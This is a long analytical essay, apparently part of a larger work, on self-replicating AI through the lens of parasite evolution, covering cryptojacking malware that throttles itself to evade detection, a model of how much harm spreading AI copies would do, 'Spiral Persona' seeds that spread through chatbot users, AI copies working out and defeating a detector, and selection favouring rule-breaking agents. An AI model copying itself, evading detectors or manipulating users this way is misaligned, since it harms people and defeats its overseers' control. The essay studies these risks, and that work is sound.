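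## Whether harming people would cost the AI anything

Cutting off a city's water supply would slow an AI's spread only if the damage also affected the AI. The AI might break the machines it runs on, alarm people enough that they hunt down its copies, or lose the workers who run the power stations, networks and chip factories it needs. If all of these effects were negligible, the AI would face no virulence trade-off, because it could do any amount of harm without reducing its chance to spread.

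For years, criminals have made money from other people's computers, so there is already evidence about broken machines and alarmed owners. In cryptojacking, they secretly use these computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a chance of payment. The criminals earn more by using more processor time, and the owner pays for the electricity. Crawley and Tanaka regard cryptojacking as a precedent for AI agents that take over machines to run more agents.

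### Damage to the AI's own machines

Loapi was a malicious Android app that mined cryptocurrency, among other things. Kaspersky's *From Crypto Currency Mining to DDos Attacks* (2017) reports that it worked a test phone so hard that the phone heated up and its battery could deform. Kaspersky doubts the app's developers wanted this, since they earned money only while the app kept running, and blames their inattention to how heavily it loaded the phone. Breaking a phone therefore lost them income, but that didn't make them careful enough to avoid it.

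An intruder loses much less from slow damage. *STRIKE* (2026), a review of types of cybercrime, notes that cryptojacking shortens the life of hardware. This harms the intruder only if it would still be on the machine when the hardware failed. If the owner will remove it after ten days, it loses nothing by wearing out a processor in three years instead of five. Likewise, a parasite loses nothing from slow damage to a short-lived host that will die of something else first.

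This deterrent also protects only the machines that the AI uses. An AI could keep a hospital's server running and still leave no room on it for patients' records.

### Detection and removal

Mining malware often uses less of the processor than it could. *SoK* (2021), a survey of such malware, gives the example of a miner limited to 20% of the processor's capacity. The Register's *How polite* (2018) quotes Johannes Ullrich, head of research at the security training organisation SANS, who found that the latest miners were harder to detect because they were "less greedy". *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) analysed 1.2 million malicious miners from 2007 to 2019. Some mine only when the computer is idle, and others cut back when the owner opens a program that shows what is using the processor.

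Limiting a miner's processor use costs the criminals money. A miner limited to 20% earns about a fifth as much per hour, so the limit pays only if the miner lasts more than five times as long as an unlimited one. Miners can last a long time, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) mention one in *CryptoGuard*, called WatchDog, that ran undetected for two years. They also ran deliberately slowed miners alongside ordinary web servers and databases. The miners' processor use was similar to or lower than that of the legitimate programs, so an alarm triggered by high use would not have reliably distinguished them.

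This is good evidence that conspicuous use of a machine puts an intruder at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that an AI would evolve to limit its use of a machine, because people wrote these limits into the software.

Less harm per hour does not always mean less harm in total. A miner that uses 20% of a processor for two years takes as much processor time as one that runs at full power for nearly five months. It therefore does far more damage than a full-power miner that is caught within a week.

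Some malware reduces only the harm that people are likely to notice. Aqua Security's *perfctl* describes a program that has attacked Linux servers for three to four years. When someone logs in, the program stops all conspicuous activity until the server is idle again. At other times, its cryptocurrency miner uses all of the processor's capacity.

Perfctl also shuts down competing malware, as many Linux miners do. According to Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners*, one of the first things many of them do on a new machine is look for rival miners, kill them and make sure they can't run again. A miner gains less by holding back if a rival will take whatever it leaves, just as a mild strain of a pathogen gains little if a harsher one is killing the same host. Removing the rival would make restraint more worthwhile, but this may not be why miners do it. Mertens (2018), in *The Crypto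 Miners Fight For CPU Cycles*, found a miner that kills others and gives the simpler explanation that doing so gets it more processor time and so more money.

Other miners show no restraint. TechNadu's *Cryptocurrency Miners Are Fighting for Resources on Linux Systems* reports that some kill legitimate programs too, which risks early detection, and suggests that their operators want short periods of complete control. This can make sense if the miner will soon be removed anyway.

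Removing AI copies favours milder ones only if they survive longer. Park and colleagues built a detector that recognises miners by the pattern of requests they make to the operating system, so a miner doesn't escape it just by slowing down. On 123 real samples, its two stages scored about 96% and 92% on a measure that penalises both missed miners and false alarms. A detector like this could remove many AI copies, but the survivors would be the best disguised, not necessarily the least harmful. In the R0 formula, the level of virulence that maximises spread rises when infections end more often for reasons unrelated to virulence. Defenders who removed mild and harmful copies equally quickly could therefore favour the ones that took as much as possible before they were caught.

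A large operation can attract attention even if each machine runs quietly. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found criminals on underground forums recommending fewer than 2,000 hijacked machines as a good compromise between earning more and lasting longer. These criminals were mainly worried about mining pools, services that combine the work of many miners and can ban suspicious users. An AI that relied on a hosting company or a model provider would have a similar reason to stay small. But the forums also explained how to hide larger networks from the pools, so criminals could grow and still stay hidden.

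Cryptojacking doesn't show how strongly people would respond to deaths. The owner of a hijacked computer can notice that it is slow and look for the cause. If an elderly person dies because an AI has helped push up the price of electricity, the family has no reason to look for the AI. But a series of deaths in hospitals whose computers had all failed would prompt a much larger investigation than a slow laptop does. So the risk of removal should restrain an AI most when the harm is obvious and easy to trace, and hardly at all when it is spread thinly over many people.

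### Losing the people who keep the machines running

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans today would also destroy itself, because it needs electricity and people run the power plants. Some places would keep power for a while, since solar panels need little attention and some hydroelectric plants might run unattended for weeks or months. But cables, pumps and cooling systems would eventually fail, with no one to replace them.

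In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone for when AIs would no longer depend on people to survive. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings, and later to mine quartz, make chips from it and build new data centres. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves.

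Dependence on people gives a far-sighted AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it protects fewer people than it seems to. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss how many people an AI population would need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, though he is unsure of the number. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and robots can do only 99% of the work there, someone has to be there to do the rest.

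Eighty million people are about 1% of the world's population. They would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI would indirectly depend on many more. But it could still lose a large share of humanity without losing the labour it needs. It could also mistreat the people it did need. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over while people still did key physical tasks, and that the systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems lacked.

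Any damage to the AI from harming people might also come too late to affect which copies spread. If everyone who makes chips died, existing chips would keep working for years. Each successful copy in the Palisade study took at most an hour, so the AI could go through thousands of generations before a chip shortage affected it. Deaths from COVID-19 likewise come too late to reduce the virus's transmission much.

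### A model of how much harm pays

The following model is an illustration made up for this comparison, and nobody has measured any of its numbers. Let h be the harm that an AI does, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most it could do). Suppose that more harmful behaviour brings in more resources, but with diminishing returns, and adds b√h to the AI's monthly growth rate. Removal of its copies subtracts rh, and the loss of human labour subtracts dh. Net growth is then:

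b√h − (r + d)h

It is highest where a little more harm brings in exactly as much as it costs:

b / (2√h) = r + d

h = (b / (2(r + d)))²

With b = 0.4, r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the AI grows fastest at h = (0.4 / 0.8)² = 0.25. If people are worse at removing it (r = 0.1) and it no longer needs them (d = 0), the formula gives 4, which is above the maximum, so the AI grows fastest at h = 1. With b = 0.4, this happens whenever r and d add up to 0.2 or less.

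In this version, a single AI population bears the whole cost of the harm it does. Suppose instead that there are 100 lineages, each descended from a different AI, and that they all rely on the same power stations. If one lineage's activities kill some of the engineers, all 100 lose electricity. Each therefore bears only a hundredth of the labour cost it causes, or 0.001 instead of 0.1, and does best at:

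h = (0.4 / (2 × 0.301))² ≈ 0.44

As the table shows, no lineage has an incentive to cause less harm. Each lineage's labour cost is 0.1 times the average harm level of all 100 lineages, and its own harm level has a weight of only one hundredth in that average.

| What the other 99 lineages do | Monthly growth of a lineage at h = 0.25 | Monthly growth of a lineage at h = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
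| Stay at 0.44 | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The lineages face a tragedy of the commons. Each one grows faster at 0.44 than at 0.25, whatever the others do. But when all of them are at 0.44, they grow at 0.089, compared with 0.100 when all are at 0.25.

If the lineages didn't need people, they would also do best at about 0.44. So with 100 lineages, dependence on human labour has almost no effect on how much harm each one does. Removal still restrains them in the model because it falls on the lineage that provoked it. If defenders responded to one lineage by cleaning every machine they could find, the losses would be shared too, and the restraint would weaken.

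The model's weakest assumption is that harm increases with growth. An AI could grow quickly on idle servers without hurting anyone. One in a power grid's control system could kill many people and gain nothing by it. The loss of human labour is also unlikely to hurt the AI in proportion to the number of workers lost. The effect might be close to zero until some essential group of workers was gone, and then become ruinous.

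The lineages might also cooperate. Pathogens benefit more from lower virulence when the strains in a host are closely related, and copies of one set of weights are about as closely related as possible. If all 100 lineages acted as one, the best harm level would go back to 0.25. However, a lineage that stopped cooperating would outgrow the rest.

### Whether an early outbreak would be milder

In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel argues that an early outbreak of self-replicating AI might be the best case. While AI still depended on people, evolution would select against strains that wiped people out. The escaped AIs might use few resources and copy themselves slowly to avoid an investigation, while nudging people to build more computers. The outbreak would also prompt people to develop defences. The worst case would be an outbreak after AI had stopped needing people but before people had built those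 defences.

Part of this argument assumes that viruses tend to become less deadly, but the later history of the myxoma virus shows that this isn't a general rule. The bigger problem, as with the 100 lineages, is that selection doesn't act against a strain for harming something all strains need unless that strain suffers more than its competitors do.

An early outbreak could still be less dangerous than a late one. Copies that avoided notice would survive longer, as quiet miners do, even if they took no account of the power supply. People would still run the data centres and could switch them off. Turtel's point about defences also holds if the first outbreak is small enough to learn from.

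A reader commenting on Boudry's essay makes a related argument, that an AI with a history of close ties to humans would face selection against virulence. The reasoning is that the more closely a parasite is tied to one host species, the more it loses by killing its host. But the AI's history matters less than what it needs to spread. A model trained on human writing and built to please its users could still end up copying itself between servers without needing any users. Selection would then act on how well it spread between servers.

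### Whether parasites' failure to exterminate their hosts is reassuring

Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, meaning it will reproduce without human control over which variants are copied. He thinks it would be very hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt would favour the copies best at evading it. He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt down the feral ones. He does not expect feral AI to end the world, arguing that parasites seldom wipe out their host species and predators usually leave some prey alive.

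His best evidence is that computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s and have never come close to taking over the internet or causing civilization to collapse. Slammer, for example, spread faster than anyone could respond, but most computers were not vulnerable to it. This record is less reassuring about AI that can find new weaknesses on its own, which older worms could not do. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the agent chose a different approach for each target.

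The argument from parasites is weaker. The hosts of a self-replicating AI would be computers, so the closest equivalent of a parasite sparing its host is an AI that leaves some computers working. People would be like the eelgrass limpet, which died out although the disease never infected it. Avoiding extinction is also little reassurance, since the myxoma virus did not exterminate Australia's rabbits but left only a small fraction of them in the farming areas.

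Boudry admits that humans are an exception to his rule about predators, since our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He attributes this to the gap in intelligence and technology, and adds that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones, not just with large, dumb animals. The hunting probably also continued because people ate many kinds of food, so they could keep killing the last members of a rare species without starving when it was gone.

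### Computers that run without people as a reservoir

The pathogens that have driven species extinct usually had somewhere else to live, such as the tadpoles and healthy-looking frogs that carry the chytrid fungus. Similarly, a self-replicating AI could survive the loss of people if it had computers that ran without them.

At present the AI would be more like a pathogen without a reservoir. If it harmed so many people that power stations and networks broke down, it would lose machines, and the harm would probably slow. But a billion people might die before that happened, because the AI would start losing machines only when too few people were left to keep them running.

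Even that limit would disappear once enough computers could run without people. In the earlier reservoir example, the infection rate stayed the same however few vulnerable hosts were left. An AI in an automated data centre could also keep diverting a river for cooling after no one was left in the town downstream.

A reservoir doesn't guarantee extinction, though. In the same example, the hosts died out only if they caught the infection faster than births could replace them. To wipe people out, an AI that no longer needed them would also have to harm them faster than they could recover, move away or fight back. Turtel is right that a late outbreak would lack a limit that an early one has, and Boudry is right that extinction would not automatically follow. Parasites that need their hosts rarely drive them extinct, but that is weak evidence about an AI that doesn't need people.

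### Signs that AI needs people less

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They agree on much of what would have to change first, so watching how robots and factories change could settle some of their disagreement.

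The most direct sign would be machines that stayed in working order with nobody on site, which would take robots that can replace a failed pump or repair a power line, and can also repair each other. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. Such a robot would add to the maintenance work instead of replacing the people who do it. He also doubts that today's robots can handle objects well enough, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Cotra thinks the robots' software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies.

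The number of useful robots matters too. Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions, while Lee talks about 100 million or a billion. If companies made 10,000 capable robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. But the doubling would have to start with capable robots, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether current models qualify. Lee is also wary of assuming that a working machine will spread quickly. He once thought small delivery robots were about to appear everywhere, and six years later they still hadn't, although the company he visited had grown.

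Chip factories would be one of the hardest things to automate, because many of their workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. Lee thinks that if all these workers disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. A new factory that reached normal output without experienced staff would be strong evidence for her view. Robots that only carried wafers between machines would be much weaker evidence, since factories have already automated many routine tasks.

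An AI's dependence on people could also fall gradually, long before it needed no workers at all. Cotra suggests tracking how many people a given AI population would need and how much expertise they would need. An AI that needed a million engineers would be much more vulnerable to losing people than one that could instruct anyone through an earpiece.

All this would be hard to build in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that robots might need only about a year to build the necessary industry, but that this industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Cotra thinks a highly intelligent AI might instead direct laboratory research that leads to microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would be harder to spot, because people counting robots and inspecting chip factories could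 miss it.

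## AI personas that spread through their users

A chatbot can play a character, or persona, that encourages its user to post text online. If other people paste that text into their own chatbots and get a similar persona, the text has spread with their help. The chatbot still runs on a company's servers, but the text needs human time and attention to get from one chat to the next. The user is therefore a host too, which is an exception to the idea that AI lives on computers rather than people. An agent that copies its own files can spread without a human host.

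### What Lopez observed in 2025

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes such personas, based on a manual search of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they keep bringing up spirals, along with recursion and awakening. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden increase at the start of April.

In a typical case, a user announces in April that their AI has "awakened". In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the AI wrote, and soon posts about little else. By June the pair have started a project. By July the AI is writing nearly everything the account posts, and some personas hold long conversations with each other through users who copy and paste the replies. In August many users lose interest. Lopez says the timing varies a lot and that she ordered the stages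 this way partly to tell the story.

Some of the projects help the personas spread. Users publish "seeds", short prompts that lead a chatbot to adopt such a persona, and "spores", which describe a particular persona so that someone can restart it elsewhere. Other users campaign for AI rights or write manifestos in the hope that later models will train on them. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, she reports that about 30% of cases led to a project.

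The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, although users could move a persona to Gemini, Claude or other models. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so something else must have changed by April 2025. Lopez suspects an update on 27 March. ChatGPT began to remember past chats on 10 April, and OpenAI released a notoriously flattering version later that month, but both came after the rise had started. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) point out in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that nobody has yet measured how big the rise was.

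Lopez's sample shows that the pattern exists, but not how common or harmful it is. She found people through their public posts, so she would have missed anyone who did not post about their persona, and she had few chat transcripts. She lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors. But she had no comparison group, so these traits may partly reflect who posts in such forums. She thinks psychosis is the exception, but she considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce their users' false beliefs.

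### The text as the replicator

*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the persona is only a symptom and that the replicator is the pattern of text that produces it. This pattern can live in both models and people and, like a virus, can't do anything by itself.

If he is right, a kind persona can be part of a harmful pattern. Suppose a persona tells its user that it is afraid of being deleted, and the user stays up night after night posting its pleas. The persona may show no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. But text that produces frightened personas could spread better than text that produces contented ones, and exhaust more users. The harm would be a side effect of spreading, as it is when the chytrid fungus harms frogs.

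Something similar may have helped GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days, after users protested. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who said many of the messages asking for its return were clearly written by GPT-4o. The model remained available until 13 February 2026, according to AI Coachella Valley's *GPT-4o Retires on Valentine's Eve* (2026). But people also had ordinary reasons to want it back, such as liking how it wrote, so the campaign doesn't show that selection had favoured pleading personas.

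### How each route should affect the user

Douglas applies the virulence trade-off to four ways in which the text could spread.

| Route | What the text needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low, possibly even a benefit |
| Posts on Reddit, Discord and similar sites | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
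| Posts that later models train on | To upload the text once | Potentially the highest |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing | Unclear, with no selection against harming people |

Even when a persona can spread by a route that still works after its user is harmed, the harm doesn't necessarily help it spread. A manifesto can still reach a training set if its author later has a breakdown, but the breakdown doesn't make that more likely. On social media, a breakdown might help the manifesto spread, because Douglas notes that dramatic breakdowns attract attention.

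The first route also depends on what counts as a host. A persona that reappears in a new chat every day makes many copies if each chat is a host, but if each person is a host, its R0 is zero unless the user passes the text on to someone else. Without that, the persona lasts a long time but doesn't spread, and selection for long relationships would do little to make such personas common.

Lopez's data can't test the ranking, because the private relationships that Douglas expects to be mildest are the ones she would have missed.

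There is better evidence on the fourth route. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how ideas spread between AI agents with no people involved. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models refused to pass them on. So even if the text doesn't need a healthy user to spread, the models' training can limit the spread of harmful versions. A brief warning in the agents' instructions also stopped nearly all the spread. These protections are weaker where agents run on more compliant models, and some harmful ideas still spread.

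### The test for late 2026

Douglas expects strong selection to make the texts specialise, because one that suits a private relationship is unlikely to be the best one for Reddit. This should produce strains that behave differently and attract different people. He wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked alike in late 2026. If single personas used several routes at once, that would count against the comparison with parasites.

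The evidence leans against strong selection, but nobody seems to have published the survey that would settle the question. In August 2026, Pollak and colleagues still described a shared style with the spiral as its central image, but they cite Lopez for the spiral's importance, so their account partly repeats the 2025 evidence. Lopez's cases also mixed routes from the start. One coded plan she deciphered called for daily posts on X, daily comments on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium.

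No strain that spreads successfully from AI to AI has been found either. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread self-replicating ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

Douglas acknowledges that there may have been too little time for selection to have much effect. If a generation takes two weeks, only about 20 fit between February and November 2026, and a small number of users would produce few variants to select from. He accepts that even if this is the explanation, parasitology would still have turned out to be a poor guide to what happens.

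His other predictions are harder to check:

- He expected useful behaviour, such as spreading seeds, to persist while decorations like spirals changed. The spiral's survival would count against this, except that he also allows that spirals may help the text spread. This is plausible, since Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas generally spread less well without their mystical and science-fiction themes.
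- He expected personas to become harder to detect within months if companies tried to suppress them. Some were already exchanging coded messages in 2025, so the codes alone prove little. One would have to show that concealment increased after a crackdown.
- He expected very mild and very harmful cases to become more common than those in between. Checking this would require records of how users fared, including those who never posted.

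### Descent or a shared origin

Two personas can resemble each other because one descends from the other, or because the same model tends to produce both. Selection between strains requires descent. If the seed only triggers a persona the model already tends to produce, a slightly better seed has little to pass on. Douglas suggests prions as an even better comparison than viruses. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and they can also arise spontaneously.

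The blog post *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) applies this point to the word "ache", which many personas use for their lack of memory between chats. Lopez thinks the shared word might be a sign of sentience. The post objects that the models learned from largely the same text, and that users copied the personas' writing from one model to another. Models released later could also have trained on that writing.

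Several findings favour a shared origin. CivAI reports that GPT-4o produced the spiral ideas with little prompting, and that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other drifted towards similar themes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it is unlikely to have learned much from posts made in April.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the most direct test. They had a language model write texts meant to spread between agents, then repeatedly rewrite the most successful ones. Talk of resonance appeared in 29% of texts the model wrote from scratch and 22% of those that did well after selection. Science-fiction talk of "nodes" fell from 86% to 79%. If selection were the main reason for these themes, they should have become more common, so they probably come mostly from how the model already writes.

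Descent also happens. One of Lopez's readers reports that a short text recreated the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though reasoning models tended to drop it. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, texts that agents copied word for word mostly kept their content. When agents paraphrased, the message often changed while continuing to spread. For example, a text about AI rights lost its references to rights but kept the idea of a chain of minds. Reddit users copy and paste their seeds, which could therefore preserve small improvements for selection to act on.

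The question is how many cases each process causes. Suppose GPT-4o starts 100 cases a month without a seed, and each case leads to half a new one through posts. The first 100 lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and so on, totaling 200. That would look like an epidemic, although R0 is only 0.5 and the text couldn't keep spreading on its own. GPT-4o would be the reservoir, and if it no longer produced new cases, fewer than one would be left after seven rounds.

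Events after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o are roughly consistent with this. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. A reader of Douglas's essay says the withdrawal seems to have stopped new cases from forming in large numbers. But neither Lopez nor the reader compared the accounts with ordinary ones, which also go quiet. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes users moving their AI partners from GPT-4o to Claude. These moves keep old cases going without creating new ones.

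Fewer visible cases might also mean that the personas have become less conspicuous. *abramdemski's Shortform* speculates that newer models induce less psychosis because they are better at detecting when someone is watching.

Researchers could settle much of the dispute over whether these personas descend from one another. The blog post suggests asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gaps between chats, and training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral posts and one without. If the model trained without them produced the same vocabulary, that vocabulary could have arisen without spreading from persona to persona. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) takes a similar approach to an older persona, Sydney, which Microsoft's Bing chatbot had in early 2023. It collects 4,536 stories from 12 models to trace Sydney, and includes stories told without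 any assigned persona for comparison.

### Whether willing users are hosts

One of Lopez's readers objects that the users may be trying to help. If they believe a conscious being is in trouble, they choose to post on its behalf out of misguided altruism, whereas a parasite's host usually has no choice. The reader compares Lopez's account to describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning that Christians believe it is true.

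Lopez replies that consent doesn't affect whether the persona is parasitic. A fungus that controls an ant's behaviour would still be a parasite even if the ant felt happy and wanted to share the feeling.

People can willingly spread something that harms them, but their beliefs about it affect how fast it spreads. A user who thinks an AI persona is conscious has a reason to post about it that a user who thinks it is a flattering story lacks. Any estimate of the persona's R0 would therefore have to account for what users believe about it.

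Whether a particular persona is a parasite then depends on whether its user ends up worse off. Some users say they do. One reader describes months of hardly eating or sleeping, during which they broke an arm and felt no pain. Lopez also mentions cases in which a persona prevented a suicide. A study that followed users over time, alongside similar people who use chatbots without such a persona, could show which outcome is more common. It could also help show whether the personas create grandiose beliefs or reinforce those that users already have.

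### Selected or designed

Another objection is that an AI can work out what will persuade people and write it directly, without waiting for selection. Douglas replies that design and selection can work together, as they do in human cultures, where people refined ways of preparing food over generations without knowing why the methods worked.

Lopez's evidence shows some design, since users and their personas write seeds for a purpose and test them. Under the coded plan, newcomers were to paste a seed into several AI systems and report the results. Keeping the seeds that work is still selection, but it is deliberate, like a plant breeder's. A dated archive of seeds could show how much of the improvement came from planning and how much from trial and error.

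## What planning and adaptation change

Pathogens adapt only through selection, without foresight. The myxoma virus changed in Australia because some variants infected more rabbits than others. The Reddit users who write seeds and keep the ones that work combine selection with planning. An AI could adapt through selection too, but it might also be able to work out what is stopping it, rewrite its own instructions or code, and pass the changes on.

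### Adapting by selection and by planning

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of an AI, and their number would normally double every day. A new detector removes three quarters of them after each doubling, so the population halves instead. One copy has a quirk that the detector misses, and its descendants inherit the quirk. After t days, the numbers are roughly:

Ordinary copies = 10,000 × 0.5^t

Copies with the quirk = 2^t

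After seven days, the population has shrunk by 98%, to 78 ordinary copies and 128 with the quirk. By day 14 it is above 16,000, and the detector misses nearly all of the copies. None of them has any information about what the detector looks for. If no copy had the quirk, the AI would die out in about two weeks.

Now suppose the copies can plan. One compares the copies that disappeared with those that survived, takes a day to work out what the detector looks for, and sends the others a fix. The population drops to 5,000 and then starts doubling again.

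| | Selection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually many generations | As long as it takes to find a change that works, possibly less than one generation |
| Variation | Some copies must already differ in a useful way that their descendants inherit | None needed at the start |
| Information | None about the obstacle | A good enough understanding of the obstacle |
| Who gets the improvement | Descendants of the copies that had it | Any copy that receives the message |
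| Main weakness | Cannot prepare for a new obstacle | A mistaken plan can spread to every copy |

According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model could predict what it needs to survive and then look for code that provides it. An AI may therefore not have to write that code itself. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, but they can't search for the gene they need.

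How much of itself an AI can redesign depends on what it is made of. An agent can rewrite its text files in seconds, but changing its model's weights requires training. If the model runs on a company's servers, the agent may have no access to the weights.

Mistakes can spread just as easily as improvements. In the Hugging Face hack, an agent mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Chassang (2026) recounts in *Interactive Alignment* that another agent found the message board about ten hours after it started, accepted this belief and then organised hundreds of other agents.

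### Programs that evolve and programs that don't

*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a virtual world created by the ecologist Tom Ray, in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs that copied themselves faster took over first. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs in order to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites and by programs that were immune.

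Tierra is good evidence that parasitic programs can arise without anyone designing them. But it contained nothing that corresponds to people, so it provides little evidence about how an evolving AI would affect them. Ray also built it for evolution, so it doesn't establish whether self-replicating programs generally evolve.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested this in Avida, a similar system. They generated three billion random programs and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could do the same. They let each evolve for 1,000 generations in ten separate runs. Most became more than twice as good at reproducing. About 3% did not, and the researchers called these sterile.

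In a longer experiment, they rewarded programs for solving logic problems. All 58 of the random replicators they tested evolved the ability to solve at least one. The standard replicator, which a person had written, did worst, evolving such an ability in only one of ten runs. So a program designed to copy itself well may be bad at evolving.

Ordinary computer viruses are an extreme case, since they copy themselves many times but, as LaBar and colleagues mention, seem unable to evolve. A likely reason is that computers copy files almost perfectly, and the rare error usually breaks the program. Some viruses alter their own code to hide from antivirus software, but a programmer built in that disguise, and it doesn't give the virus new abilities.

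Language-model agents may evolve more easily than viruses. If a random change turns "rent a server" into "rent a cheap server", the instruction still works and might even work better. The texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied kept spreading after agents paraphrased them. Exact copies of a model's weights, however, do not vary, so selection cannot act on them until somebody or something retrains them.

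Speed is the other limit on blind selection. Hendrycks (2023) suggests in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes, but copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade study. At that pace, it would take three to six weeks to reach 1,000 generations, the length of the first Avida experiment. If copies on cheap devices needed four days per generation, reaching 1,000 would take 11 years. An AI that could plan would probably have changed itself many times by then, so planning is likely to matter more than blind selection early in an outbreak.

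### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI even if it never escapes, because companies and armies compete. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they tend to earn more, and other companies copy them. Careful developers may still build altruistic AIs, but Hendrycks argues that these will lose out to selfish ones, meaning AIs with no motivation to cooperate with humans.

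Selection in a market can favour either law-breaking or law-abiding agents. The outcome in the example depends on how often companies get caught and what happens when they do. If fines regularly exceed the profits from breaking the law, the law-abiding agents do better.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that selection among AIs is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild, because people choose which AIs to copy and can choose docile ones. The more that intelligent planning directs an evolutionary process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that evolved in animals. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

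Chassang's paper simulates what might happen when people no longer choose. In the simulation, AI runs 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, and two farms must trade to make beer. Each farm sends some beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Each round, 40 farms die, and the surviving farms that have invested most are most likely to take over the empty places. The new farms inherit the written rules of the farms that expanded, and a language model interprets and revises those rules.

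Every farm begins with a rule to give humans at least half of the beer it makes. If one farm kept all its beer, it could invest twice as much as each of the others. Unless it died early by chance, its descendants would be in the majority after about 15 rounds. In the simulation, the sharing rules mostly weakened gradually, and humans received 14% of the beer over 100 rounds.

This is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because the simulation also overwrites rules at random. In each round, each farm has a 25% chance of having one of its ten rule slots rewritten. If all slots are equally likely to be chosen, any one rule has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten per round, and only about 8% of lineages would keep the original sharing rule for 100 rounds even without selection.

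But the overwriting was equally common in other versions, where humans did better. They got 22% when farms refused to trade with farms that didn't share, and 27% when farms also shunned partners that were willing to trade with anyone. Such strict rules backfire when selfish farms are common. If a fraction u of the farms is selfish, a strict farm that gives away half its beer can invest (1 − u)/2 on average, while a selfish farm can invest u, so selfish farms do better once they exceed a third of the population. Chassang got the best result, 33%, from farms that relaxed their rules when sharing became rare, but sharing still declined over time.

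### Whether people are still breeding AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a distinction much like Boudry and Friederich's. Their PNAS abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines which AIs survive. They think current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

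One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which versions are better.

They also doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect their ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive them and escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that gets better at finding flaws in software also gets better at leaving its test environment, whatever its developers wanted from it.

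Boudry also objects that even when many people do the selecting, the harm would still come from human intentions. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and a spammer might keep whichever agents get past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval dog breeding, which nobody coordinated either. His objection is a reason to go after the spammer, but it doesn't make the spammer's agents any easier to contain if they later start copying themselves.

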